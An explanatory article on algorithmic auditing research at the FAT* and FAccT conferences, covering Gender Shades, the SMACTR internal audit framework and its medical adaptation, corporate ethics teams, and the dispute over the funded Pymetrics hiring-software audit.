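# Algorithmic auditing research at the FAT* and FAccT conferences

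## What is an algorithmic audit, and what have outside audits achieved?

An algorithmic audit evaluates an algorithmic system against stated expectations and is meant to help hold the people responsible for the system to account. The system may be a program that ranks job applicants, a face-recognition product, or the software that selects which posts a social network shows. Journalists, academics, consultants, regulators and companies' own staff carry out audits. Much of the research on them has appeared at the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), an academic meeting of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing.

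The conference first met as FAT* on 23 and 24 February 2018 at New York University's law school, with 17 peer-reviewed papers. It grew out of workshops on fairness in machine learning, and its organisers wanted to bring together computer scientists, statisticians, lawyers and social scientists. According to FAccT's historical note, the conference affiliated with ACM in 2019 and changed its name immediately after the 2020 meeting.

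Audits of this general kind are much older. In the 1940s and 1950s, American civic groups worked with researchers to document racial discrimination. In the 1970s, the federal housing department sponsored large studies in which testers sought homes to compare the treatment of Black and white applicants. Later researchers sent employers fictitious résumés that differed only in signals of race or sex. In the social sciences, an audit is a field experiment on discrimination. Computing researchers adopted the term but use it more loosely. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, observe that people now apply it to almost any empirical study of an algorithm.

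Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define an audit more narrowly, as an independent assessment of an identified target against articulated expectations, with accountability as its explicit or implicit aim. The auditors must be separate from the team that built the system, but they can work for the same company. A study in which researchers train their own model to illustrate a fairness problem does not qualify, because it has no real target and nobody is accountable for the result.

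An audit differs from an ordinary performance test in that it aims at accountability, though the measurements can be identical. An engineer who computes a classifier's error rate before release is running a performance test, and the team may never share the result. Someone outside the team who computes the same error rate is conducting an audit if they compare it with what the vendor promised or the law requires, and report it to people who can demand a change.

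### Who audits, and with what evidence

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of people in the field, sorts audits by the auditor's relation to the auditee, the organisation responsible for the system. In a first-party or internal audit, the auditee's own employees do the work. Amazon, for example, abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women, as news outlets reported in 2018. In a second-party audit, the auditee hires an outside contractor. Pymetrics, a candidate-screening company, hired the computer scientists Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove to examine its code and test it on deliberately biased data. A third-party auditor has no contract with the auditee. One example is the investigative news organisation ProPublica, which examined Northpointe's software for scoring criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica showed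 that the scores falsely flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders at higher rates than white defendants.

Second- and third-party audits are usually both called external, but Birhane and colleagues call any auditor with a contract "internal". Employees usually have the best access to a system, and frameworks such as SMACTR (2020) describe how they can examine it before launch, but companies seldom publish what their employees find. Outsiders without a contract can publish their findings if they can gather the evidence.

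Bandy (2021) catalogued several auditing methods in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, a review of 62 audits. Auditors can read a system's source code, if they can get it, or scrape the system by sending it many queries and recording the answers. They can also write programs, known as sock puppets, that pose as users, or recruit real people. The Markup, a news organisation, asked a panel of volunteers to install a browser that collected data from their Facebook and YouTube accounts. Sock puppets let a researcher vary one characteristic at a time, which donated data do not, but donated data come from real users.

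Outside auditors of the big platforms work almost entirely from the systems' outputs, which they most often collect by scraping. *WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024) reviewed 176 peer-reviewed audits of online platforms. Of these, 87 scraped results without modelling any particular kind of user, 48 modelled users with specific characteristics, and 32 relied on crowdsourcing. Only one examined code, and that code was open source.

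### Gender Shades

The best-known outside audit in this literature is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which appeared at the first conference. Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company behind Face++, that label a photographed face as male or female. They submitted images and read the labels that came back, as any software developer could.

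Buolamwini and Gebru first needed more balanced test data. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 percent of one existing benchmark of face photographs and 86.2 percent of another. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4 percent of the first, so a system could misclassify most of them and still get a good overall score. The researchers built a new benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments had many women and their populations were towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, a medical classification of skin, and the researchers grouped types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. They labelled sex from names, titles and appearance, using only two categories because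 the products did. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 percent of the new benchmark.

The table gives the percentage of faces that each product labelled wrongly in the spring of 2017.

| Product | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

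The overall error rates in the first column hide how unevenly the errors were distributed. Microsoft's overall rate of 6.3 percent comes to about 80 mistakes in 1,270 faces. The benchmark contains roughly 270 darker-skinned women, and an error rate of 20.8 percent among them comes to about 56 mistakes. About a fifth of the faces thus produced some 70 percent of the errors. Finding this concentration required dividing the faces by both sex and skin type, since either alone would have revealed only part of it. Face++ did very well on darker-skinned men and badly on darker-skinned women, so skin colour alone cannot explain its failures.

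Differences in image quality do not fully account for the gap in error rates. The European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose than the African ones, which might have caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, where the portraits were consistent and comparable in resolution, and where 91 of the 437 members had lighter skin. The same pattern appeared there. Microsoft's product made no mistakes on men or lighter-skinned women but mislabelled 23.8 percent of darker-skinned women. The audit could not establish what explains the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go together with facial shapes or styles of presentation that were scarce in the companies' training data, which none of the companies had disclosed.

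### What the companies did next

In December 2017, the auditors sent Microsoft, IBM and Face++ the paper with the company names removed, which gave all three a chance to respond before the named results became public in February 2018. Similarly, security researchers who find a flaw in software first warn its maker privately, then publicize the flaw after a fixed interval.

In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini ran the same benchmark on new versions of the three products to see what had changed. They also tested two companies that Gender Shades had not named: Amazon, because police were using its face recognition, and Kairos, a smaller firm that had publicly engaged with the audit. They reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), a paper for a different conference on AI and ethics. The figures below are the gaps, in percentage points, between each product's error rates for its worst-served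 and best-served groups.

| Company | Named in 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about 190. Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and overall accuracy also rose, but darker-skinned women still had the highest error rate of any group in every product.

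The comparison is incomplete evidence that the audit caused the improvement, because nobody measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so we don't know how much their products changed over the same months. Gender Shades also didn't choose the companies it named at random, and Kairos is an especially poor control because it had publicly responded to the audit. The companies' own statements are better evidence of influence. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their updates, so it is reasonable to conclude that the audit sped up the work at those two firms at least. These data don't show how much they would have improved without it.

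It is also unclear exactly what improved, because a company can fix the faults an audit reports without fixing related ones. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46 percent for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97 percent. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score above 99 percent. The companies did not have the benchmark before the second test, but the published paper described it well enough for anyone to rebuild it, and they may have tuned their products to it. Labelling a face male or female is also a different task from recognising whose face it is. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology later examined 189 face-recognition algorithms, it found that false matches were between 10 and 100 times more frequent for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

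Some critics of face recognition wanted companies to stop selling it to the police, however accurate it became. By June 2020, the audit was one of several pressures on these companies. That month, during nationwide protests over racial justice, IBM left the market and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to police.

### When organisations abandon an algorithm

In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied withdrawals of this kind. They examined 40 systems that critics had wanted their owners to abandon, including chatbots, hiring tools, predictive policing software and formulas for allocating welfare. They searched research articles and three databases of AI incidents, consulted academics and activists, and ran extra searches for cases outside the United States and Europe. They chose cases that covered many fields and had enough public documents to reconstruct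 a timeline, and stopped adding cases when new ones yielded no new themes. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the 40 systems. This proportion doesn't show how often campaigns succeed, because well-documented controversies are not typical and the study counted a product as abandoned if even one customer had dropped it.

Critics in these campaigns used audits to establish how a system behaved after someone had discovered it or its harms. Johnson and colleagues judge large, targeted audits "highly effective" at precipitating abandonment, and they report that many organisations cited Gender Shades when they later suspended the sale or use of face recognition. However, they based this judgement on timelines and did not compare audited systems with similar unaudited ones, and few owners explained publicly why they had given a system up. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic papers from 2018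 to 2022, 55 of them from FAccT, and found that only a subset of audits led to the accountability that their authors wanted. These findings are compatible, because successful audits are more likely to appear in a sample of famous controversies than in a sample of published papers.

Many critics never managed to carry out an audit. The City of Pittsburgh tried out a predictive policing algorithm for more than a year before the public learned that it existed. Outsiders can freely query a commercial product, but they can't query a tool that only agency social workers can operate, and they lack realistic data to test it with. In Jordan, officials refused to release the indicators of poverty that an algorithm used to allocate cash assistance. Campaigners sometimes gathered their own data instead. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers worked with home-care nurses, who filled in assessments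 for 1,200 patients to help estimate how a proposed formula would affect the patients' care. In Spain, a nonprofit telephoned women whom the police had assessed with an algorithm for predicting domestic violence.

Findings alone rarely determined whether a system was abandoned. Some owners attacked their critics. An executive of the US National Eating Disorders Association accused a woman of lying after she described harmful advice from its chatbot, then retracted the accusation when other users objected. Press coverage could bring quick results. Within weeks of an Associated Press investigation, Oregon decided to stop using a tool that screened reports of child abuse, though a US senator had also questioned the agency responsible about racial bias in the meantime. Courts could compel an unwilling owner to act, but lawsuits were slow and expensive. Lawyers for people in Idaho whose home-care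 benefits an algorithm had cut spent about 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on expert consultations before they won a settlement. Most abandonments in the collection were the owner's choice, and they did not always take the product off the market. After several cities dropped the policing software PredPol, the company renamed itself and kept selling it.

### Where outside auditors look

Auditing has since become central to the conference. Four of the six papers in FAccT's *Announcing Best Paper Awards* for 2025 concerned audits: an outside evaluation of Meta's advertising system, a method for testing whether chatbots serve speakers of different dialects equally well, a study of the bias audits that New York City requires of hiring software, and the review by Urman and colleagues. For the 2026 meeting in Montréal, FAccT (2026) accepted 325 of 985 submissions, and 115 of the accepted papers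 listed evaluation as their primary focus, more than any other area. Evaluation is a broader category than auditing and includes tests that have no particular auditee.

The growth has been concentrated in a few countries, languages and platforms. In the review by Urman and colleagues, 100 of the 176 platform audits examined the United States, followed by Germany with 24 and the United Kingdom with 10. English was the focus of 132 studies, German of 15, and Chinese and Spanish of five each. None focused on Hindi, which has about 609 million speakers. Google Search was covered by 67 studies and YouTube by 31, compared with five for TikTok and two for Instagram.

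The location of researchers partly explains the pattern, since 96 of the papers had US-based authors. But Swiss institutions contributed to 15, and no study examined Switzerland. Difficulty of access does not explain the pattern, because anyone can query these platforms from almost anywhere. The reviewers searched in English, which might have missed work in other languages. They also searched in German, French, Spanish, Italian, Russian and Mandarin and found no empirical audits, but they did not try Hindi or Arabic.

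The gaps matter because audit results generalize poorly. Even if a platform runs identical code everywhere, its ranking algorithm selects from different material in each language and country, so an audit that finds no problems in English-language searches in the United States is weak evidence about what the company shows people in India.

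## How can a company audit its own AI system?

An outside audit such as Gender Shades usually begins after a product is on sale, when it may already have harmed people. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) proposed that companies also audit their own systems during development. Their procedure, SMACTR, is named after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google, and the ninth, Deborah Raji, was a fellow at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include Google.

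### The argument for auditing before launch

Outsiders can often see only a system's outputs. Companies tend to treat training data and earlier versions of a model as trade secrets, so an outsider who measures a high error rate may be unable to trace it to the decision that caused it. Employees can read the design documents, question the engineers and inspect the data. They can also object while the company can still change the design. Raji and colleagues include abandoning the product among the possible results of an audit, if the risks outweigh the benefits.

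"Closing the AI Accountability Gap" argues that ordinary quality assurance is not enough, because a system can work reliably and still cause harm, just as a power plant can reliably produce electricity while polluting its surroundings. The paper therefore proposes a separate evaluation that measures the product against the company's declared ethical principles. At least 63 initiatives had issued such principles by 2019, and critics complained that they were vague and hard to enforce. The paper's auditing framework, SMACTR, is partly an attempt to make such principles specific enough for an auditor to check.

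Raji and colleagues describe the process as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and consider the slowness useful in an industry that releases products quickly. They also want auditors to follow the same published procedure each time, so that product teams find it harder to dismiss unwelcome results. As evidence, they cite surveys that suggest companies respect a tax audit more when the tax authority uses a fixed and vetted method.

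### What the framework borrows

Three of the framework's tools, including checklists and traceability, come from aerospace. Aerospace engineers use checklists to make sure they have considered known hazards. Raji and colleagues advise against yes-or-no questions, which encourage box-ticking, and prefer to ask engineers how they assessed a risk. Traceability means linking each requirement to its source and to the part of the design that meets it. This is difficult in machine learning because engineers often can't say where a large dataset came from or what a model's weights mean.

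The third tool is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team lists the foreseeable ways a design could fail, considers the consequences of each, and decides which to prevent first. Chemical engineers and medical device makers use it. Raji and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to apply it to ethical risks in AI products.

"Closing the AI Accountability Gap" borrows the design history file from the medical device industry. US federal law requires device makers to follow set procedures during design, and the file holds the evidence that they did so. It records the requirements, reviews, tests and changes at every stage, along with a risk assessment that the maker updates as new hazards appear. Device makers must also state a product's intended use, which determines how strictly they have to control its design. The same principle applies to software, since an image classifier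 that identifies cats carries much less risk than one that identifies tumours.

Finance contributed the idea of internal controls, the routine checks a company uses to make sure its staff follow its rules. American companies built these controls more thoroughly into their accounting systems after a fraud scandal at the Equity Funding Corporation and a new law on corrupt practices in the 1970s. Internal financial auditors examine whether the controls work and typically have unrestricted access to the company's records and people.

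Auditing practices from aircraft and device manufacturing don't fit AI development neatly, as Raji and colleagues acknowledge. Those manufacturers write down requirements and document each step, whereas AI teams revise their products quickly and may never record what they originally wanted. Machine learning also combines many sources of data, so a change to one part can affect the whole model. An internal auditor may have to begin by writing the missing documents.

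### The five stages

Raji and colleagues illustrate the procedure with two hypothetical projects at an invented consulting firm, Company X. The firm's five principles are transparency, justice and non-discrimination, safety, accountability, and privacy. One client wants a smile detector that triggers the camera in a photo booth. The other wants a tool that screens for child abuse, similar to tools that some real agencies use. The researchers ran no tests for either project.

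In the scoping stage, auditors establish what the system is for and whom it could harm. The product team gives them the product's requirements and the principles it should meet. The auditors look at similar products, then write an ethical review of the proposed use and a social impact assessment. The review should draw on independent experts and members of marginalised groups, because developers may not notice their own assumptions. The assessment covers how the system might change people's health, rights, communities and ways of life, and how severe the harm could be. For the photo booth, the worst outcome seems to be annoyed or excluded customers. For the screening tool, a wrong prediction could contribute to a child's death or separate a family.

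In the mapping stage, auditors learn how the company developed the product and who made which decisions. They list the people involved, map the development process, review existing records, and interview engineers and product staff. The interview transcripts become part of the audit's documentation. Raji and colleagues want auditors to notice value judgements that look like technical choices, such as a decision to reduce false alarms even though this means missing more real cases.

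The FMEA also begins during mapping. For the screening tool, false alarms would overwhelm staff and might break up families that could have recovered, while missed cases might leave children injured or dead. The photo booth could also do harm. Its camera may exclude people by failing to respond to autistic people who express emotion differently, or to people whose culture has other norms about smiling.

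In artifact collection, auditors gather the product team's documents and use their own checklist to find out what is missing. They can sometimes require the team to write a missing document, or write it themselves. The two most important documents are the model card and the datasheet, which the product team should ideally prepare during development. A model card explains how engineers built a model, what it is for, and how well it performs for different groups of people. A datasheet describes a dataset, including how it was collected, whether it concerns people, and whether anyone reviewed the ethics of the collection. Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, who both helped write the SMACTR paper, had led the earlier papers that proposed these formats.

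The smile detector's model card warns against treating a smile as proof of happiness. Its datasheet describes CelebA, a real collection of 202,599 face images on which Company X trains the detector. *Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019) reports that 14.2 percent of the faces are darker-skinned and 85.8 percent lighter-skinned. Raji and colleagues took their figures from that paper but reversed the labels. An auditor who trusted the reversed figures would look for failures in the wrong group, so this kind of audit depends on accurate documents. Raji and colleagues don't say what documents the auditors would collect for the screening tool.

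In the testing stage, auditors try to make the system fail by choosing inputs that might provoke the failures they identified in the FMEA. The framework calls this adversarial testing. For the smile detector, they might use photographs designed to confuse it. For the screening tool, they would create varied profiles of people and change details that correlate with race or socioeconomic status, to see whether the model had learned biased associations.

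The auditors then write an ethical risk analysis chart. They estimate each failure's likelihood from how often it occurred in testing, and its severity from the impact assessment and the interviews. They combine the two into a rating of high, mid or low, giving the highest priority to failures that are both likely and dangerous. Raji and colleagues give no formula for this, so auditors must decide for themselves how to rate a very rare failure that could kill someone. In the hypothetical cases, both products put privacy at risk, since one uses children's records and the other uses faces. The smile detector also works less well for underrepresented groups, which conflicts with Company X's principle of justice.

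In the reflection stage, auditors compare the results with the principles from the scoping stage and update the risk analysis. They and the engineers write a plan to reduce the risks. An algorithmic design history file collects the documents from every stage so that later readers can reconstruct the main decisions. The audit team summarises this file in a final report.

The photo booth project goes ahead with changes. Company X could retrain the detector with more faces from underrepresented groups, leave the automatic trigger off unless the customer turns it on, and explain how the booth stores pictures. The screening tool may stall or end. Before continuing, Company X would have to ask whether the use is ethical at all and whether its team can make the tool safe enough.

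### What the company still decides

Neither of these endings depends on a pass mark. Raji and colleagues recognise that engineers will want to know how similar error rates must be across groups. Safety engineers usually define a tolerable level of risk, and the paper suggests that people working on AI ethics could develop similar standards, but it doesn't propose any. Two companies could therefore follow SMACTR, get identical test results and make opposite decisions.

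The company also chooses the principles. If they omit a harm, a product can cause it and still comply. The ethical review and the impact assessment offer some protection because they cover a wider range of effects and include outside views, though the company decides whom to invite and what to do with their advice.

Raji and colleagues leave open which systems a company should audit. They consider this question equally important and say the answer depends on the industry, the product and the audit team's resources. They also allow for a lighter version of the process, so a company could give its photo booth a full audit and its screening tool a light one, or none. The auditors cannot stop a launch. They present their findings to the product team and the company's leaders, who can still release the product despite a damning report.

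The researchers acknowledge that internal auditors "necessarily share an organizational interest with the target of the audit", and that an audit can become an exercise in managing the company's reputation. They ask auditors to be mindful of their own biases and the organisation's, which is good advice but a weak safeguard. They argue more convincingly that internal audits complement outside scrutiny by creating documents that third parties can use. This only works if outsiders can see the documents, and none of the five stages requires the company to publish them.

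The comparison with other industries has the same weakness. Raji and colleagues note that internal audits in regulated industries are only one part of a larger system of required checks. The law requires a medical device maker to keep a design history file, whereas a company that adopts SMACTR voluntarily can drop it when a deadline approaches.

An outside team can't simply carry out SMACTR instead, because the procedure assumes that the company cooperates. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), which examines the social network from outside using only part of its code, presents its method as a complement to SMACTR. Its inventory of dead ends corresponds to what SMACTR's mapping and artifact collection would yield if auditors couldn't reach the engineers or see undisclosed settings.

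### The medical version

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) adapts SMACTR for medical software. It keeps the five stages but replaces the company's own principles with the aims of medicine, chiefly patient safety and the fair distribution of care. It includes instructions for hospitals as well as developers. A hospital usually can't retrain a system it has bought, but it can have clinicians check the results, exclude patients for whom the system works badly, or stop using it.

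Liu and colleagues' version makes the risk rating more explicit. Auditors score each possible failure for severity, for frequency, and for how likely staff are to catch it before it does harm, then combine the scores into a risk priority number. In their worked example, severity and frequency run from 1 to 4. A failure scores 4 for severity if it could cause injury or death, and 4 for frequency if it happens several times a day. The number only ranks risks against each other, and they warn against treating it as a measure of safety or setting a cut-off for acceptable scores.

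They suggest a different tool, the hard stop threshold, for deciding when to stop using a system. A hospital and the others involved agree on a minimum level of performance before using the system. If monitoring shows that the system has fallen below that level, the hospital stops using it immediately. SMACTR lacks both a pass mark and the power to stop a system. The threshold partly supplies both, although the people who agree on it can still set it too low.

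Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, audited a model they had developed to detect hip fractures. They had trained it on 45,786 X-ray images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. They tested it on 400 other images from the same hospital, half of them showing fractures, using a measure that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfectly separating fractures from healthy hips. The model scored 0.994 and five radiologists scored 0.969. On 81 images from Stanford University's medical centre, the model still scored 0.980.

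Most published tests of medical AI would have stopped there or earlier, since only about a third of studies test a model on data from elsewhere. For the audit, a radiologist looked at every error and noticed that hips with abnormal bones or joints, such as those with Paget's disease, appeared among them too often. The team then labelled all such hips in the test data and found that the model got 50 percent of them wrong, compared with 2.5 percent of all images. The Stanford images also showed that the score above which the model reports a fracture, which the team had fixed beforehand, did not transfer well to the new hospital.

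The auditors recommended further monitoring of patients with deformed bones and, if the problem was confirmed, excluding them from the system's intended use. This caution is sensible because results for small subgroups can arise by chance, and Liu and colleagues advise confirming them in larger samples. Even so, the audit found a potentially dangerous weakness in a model that had outperformed specialists, and the model's developers published the finding.

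The study is weaker evidence about what companies would do, because the auditors were mostly academics, had no outside funding for it, and were not delaying a commercial launch. It also can't separate the effect of SMACTR from that of a radiologist carefully examining the errors, which might have revealed the same pattern on its own. Raji and colleagues call their own procedure "validated" but report no trial of it. None of these papers compares products that went through such an audit with similar products that did not, so they provide no controlled evidence that SMACTR prevents harm.

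### What became of the teams

Internal auditors can do their work only as long as the company employs them. Raji and colleagues call for a dedicated team of employees, but they don't specify whom the team should report to or how to protect it from managers who dislike its findings.

Two of the paper's authors soon left Google after disputes. Gebru, who had co-led its ethical AI team, left in 2020 and reports being fired for writing about the dangers of large language models and raising awareness of workplace discrimination. Google said that Gebru had resigned. Mitchell, who had publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru, left in February 2021. Google said that it had dismissed Mitchell for violating its code of conduct and security policies. That month, the company centralised its work on responsible AI (Grant and Bass, 2021, *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*) and put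 Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, in charge of the new centre (*Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team*).

Another Google team, Responsible Innovation, reviewed internal projects against the company's AI principles, which is closer to the job SMACTR describes. According to Best of AI, the team had about 30 people and conducted more than 500 reviews in 2023, including one of the Bard chatbot. That is roughly 17 reviews per person, which would leave little time for the interviews and document searches of a full SMACTR audit. No public account indicates that the team used the framework.

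In January 2024 the team lost its leader and Google began to restructure it, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reports that 90 percent of the staff moved to the trust and safety team. Some employees doubted the company's commitment. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details.

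Google has since moved some teams closer to the engineers who build its models and others further away. In April 2024 it transferred the responsible AI teams in its research division to Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory. Google's *Building for our AI future* says the company wanted them closer to where it builds its models. In August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* reported that a responsibility team of about 90 people would leave DeepMind for the global affairs organisation, nearer to the company's lobbyists. Some people inside Google worried that the team would lose independence and find it harder to identify risks in new models. Distance from the engineers could in principle make reviewers more independent, but it also makes it harder to get the documents and conversations an internal audit depends on.

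In 2021, Twitter's internal auditors published an analysis showing that the company's photo-cropping algorithm had favoured white people over Black people and women over men. In response, Twitter largely stopped cropping photographs automatically. In November 2022, about a week after Elon Musk bought the company, it cut the auditing team while laying off around half of its staff. Musk said the company was losing more than $4 million a day and had no choice.

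## Can an auditor be independent of the company that pays?

A company that hires outside auditors can't lay them off, but it still pays them and helps decide what they examine. FAccT researchers have argued about how much this matters since the 2021 conference, which published *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues. The paper describes the audit of the candidate-screening company Pymetrics. Pymetrics funded the work, and four of the eight authors, including its chief executive, were employees.

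### What the auditors found at Pymetrics

Pymetrics asks applicants to play twelve games based on psychology experiments. An employer first has some of its best staff, typically 50 to 100 people, play the same games. Pymetrics then trains a model to find applicants who play like those employees. Before releasing a model, Pymetrics tests it on the records of earlier players, usually more than 10,000, who stated their sex and race.

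The company promised that every model would satisfy the four-fifths rule, which US regulators published in 1978. Under the rule, a hiring procedure may be discriminatory if its impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, is below 0.8.

In the summer of 2020, Wilson and three colleagues at Northeastern University checked whether the software worked as promised. They read the source code and found that it calculated the ratios correctly for two sexes and five racial and ethnic groups, and that the models did not use sex or race as inputs. They also tested the software with the kind of skewed staff data a dishonest employer might supply. Each time, the software either corrected the resulting bias or flagged the model.

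The human part of the process was less secure, because the software did not stop a Pymetrics data scientist from releasing a model without testing it. The company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. The auditors considered this reasonable protection.

The auditors also checked how Pymetrics handles skipped games. It fills each gap with the median value for all players, which might have distorted the test because some groups had more gaps than others. When the auditors filled the gaps in other ways, the model they examined still passed at the company's usual cut-offs. They could not directly establish whether the test players resembled the people who would apply for a particular job.

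The auditors concluded that Pymetrics had passed, but they had agreed beforehand not to question the four-fifths rule or examine combinations of race and sex. Leaving out these combinations could hide large disparities. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply, and a model selects 50 white men, 30 white women, 30 Black men and 50 Black women. Men and women have the same selection rate, as do Black and white applicants, so the model passes. Yet it selects Black men at only 0.6 times the rate of Black women. Wilson and colleagues explain that the regulators did not recognise such combinations, and that adjusting a model to protect them could have exposed Pymetrics to legal challenges.

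They also did not examine whether the games predict job performance. Software that picked applicants at random would usually satisfy the four-fifths rule too.

### The argument over the word "third-party"

The auditors took several precautions. Pymetrics paid the full amount through a research grant to the university before it saw the results. The contract gave the company 30 days to fix any problem privately, after which the team could publish unfavorable findings. The auditors kept their choice of tests secret. Wilson's web page, *Algorithm Audits*, includes the contract, the budget and a lightly redacted final report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*. The Northeastern researchers wrote that report without the company, so readers can check the conference paper against it.

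The auditors still had to trust Pymetrics to draw the random sample of recent projects that they inspected, and they assumed that the company had acted in good faith. They later watched an employee build and release a model, which confirmed that the company's normal process matched the code they had read.

Many people in the FAccT community signed an open letter about the paper. According to *Who Audits the Auditors?*, they objected that Pymetrics was marketing the study as a peer-reviewed "third-party audit" when the company had funded it and employees had helped write it. By the usual definition, the contract made it a second-party audit. Wilson and colleagues called their work a "cooperative audit", though they said they hoped it would encourage more "third party audits".

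Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) make the critics' case most fully in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*. They argue that Pymetrics set the terms of the research, and that the team would probably not have submitted the paper if the results had contradicted the company's claims. Reviewers did not see the authors' names and may not have known who paid. Wilson also sat on the conference's executive committee when it accepted the paper. Young and colleagues compare the case to medicine, where reviews of drug trials have found that company funding is associated with results that favour the company. Such trials can be rigorous, but companies influence which results get published and how researchers interpret them.

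The suspicion about unfavourable results is speculative, since the contract protected the team's right to publish them. Young and colleagues do not identify an error in the findings, and they disclose a social relationship with the founder of a Pymetrics competitor. The comparison with medicine is stronger if applied to the whole industry, because a company that expects to fail an audit has little reason to invite one. Published audits of this kind will therefore tend to make hiring software look better than it is.

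The objection to the label is also sound. Someone who reads that a product passed a third-party audit will probably assume outsiders chose the questions. Young and colleagues cite a company blog post with "Third-Party Auditing" in its title, which they date to May 2020, before the audit took place.

The conference began asking authors for more detailed funding disclosures in 2022. It also commissioned a review of its own sponsorship, 71 percent of which came from companies that year. The review, *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023), reports that the steering committee had turned down Google and Meta as sponsors. But the conference did not ask the reviewers to consider sponsored research, so they left open whether a company should pay for and co-write a study of its own product.

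HireVue, another hiring-software company, had already commissioned a weaker audit from the consultancy ORCAA. ORCAA read the documents for one of HireVue's assessments and interviewed staff and outsiders, but did not analyse the company's data or test its models. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* reports that HireVue then misrepresented the audit in a press release and made readers sign a nondisclosure agreement to see it. If HireVue's models were as doubtful as its critics believed, this is a fairly clear case of audit washing, the use of a weak audit to make an inadequate system look credible.

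Brookings rates the Pymetrics audit well above HireVue's, and notes that the academics who audited Pymetrics had other sources of income, while the consultancy that audited HireVue depended on clients. Two cases are too few to show that this explains the difference. Ryan Carrier, whose organisation ForHumanity offers a certification course for auditors, rejected both audits. In HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022), Carrier calls such reports "a consulting gig".

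### What auditors want from the law

In "Who Audits the Auditors?", Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini investigated whether such problems were common. They catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations involved in auditing, received 152 survey responses, and held ten interviews with leaders in the field. Of the respondents, 56 had taken part in an audit.

Auditors ranked companies' unwillingness to be audited and the cost of audits as their two biggest obstacles. Several interviewees said that company lawyers would rather not know about discrimination, because knowing could create liability. Of 43 auditors, 28 said that the auditee had not committed to fixing problems by a set time, and 80 percent of auditors had recommended changes that the auditee never made. Only four of the 43 supplied a link to any results, and several blamed confidentiality agreements. Cathy O'Neil, who runs ORCAA, said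 that clients "simply won't hire me" if she demanded disclosure.

Ninety-five percent of respondents wanted the law to require audits, though 53 percent would limit the requirement to high-stakes systems. Eighty-two percent wanted compulsory disclosure, but they divided almost evenly between full results and key metrics. Accrediting auditors was much less popular, and 75 respondents ranked it last among 13 possible priorities. The survey's authors nonetheless recommend formal evaluation of auditors and suggest considering accreditation.

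Auditors would profit from a law that forced companies to hire them, so their support for one is unsurprising, but most respondents were not auditors. The sample is a bigger limitation, because the researchers recruited in English and 90 respondents were in the United States. Only 16 identified themselves as contractors and 11 as third-party auditors, too few to compare the groups reliably.

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared audits in fields such as finance, health care and environmental protection to find ways to make auditors less dependent on the organizations they audit. They found that who selects and pays the auditor varies widely. Auditors in all of these fields have some way to obtain confidential information, whereas outsiders who examine AI products often have none.

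Researchers have proposed three main remedies. The first is a public system for reporting incidents, which would let complaints from the people affected help determine what auditors examine. Pymetrics, by contrast, could exclude whole subjects from its audit. The second is a board to oversee auditors, and the third is legal protection and access for outsiders who investigate without the company's consent. One journalist interviewed for "Who Audits the Auditors?" reported worrying constantly about prosecution under a US computer-fraud law.

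A board overseeing algorithmic auditors would need to use its powers. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board oversees American accountants who audit listed companies, but Brookings reports that it has seldom used its authority and that its effect on the market is uncertain.

### New York City makes audits compulsory

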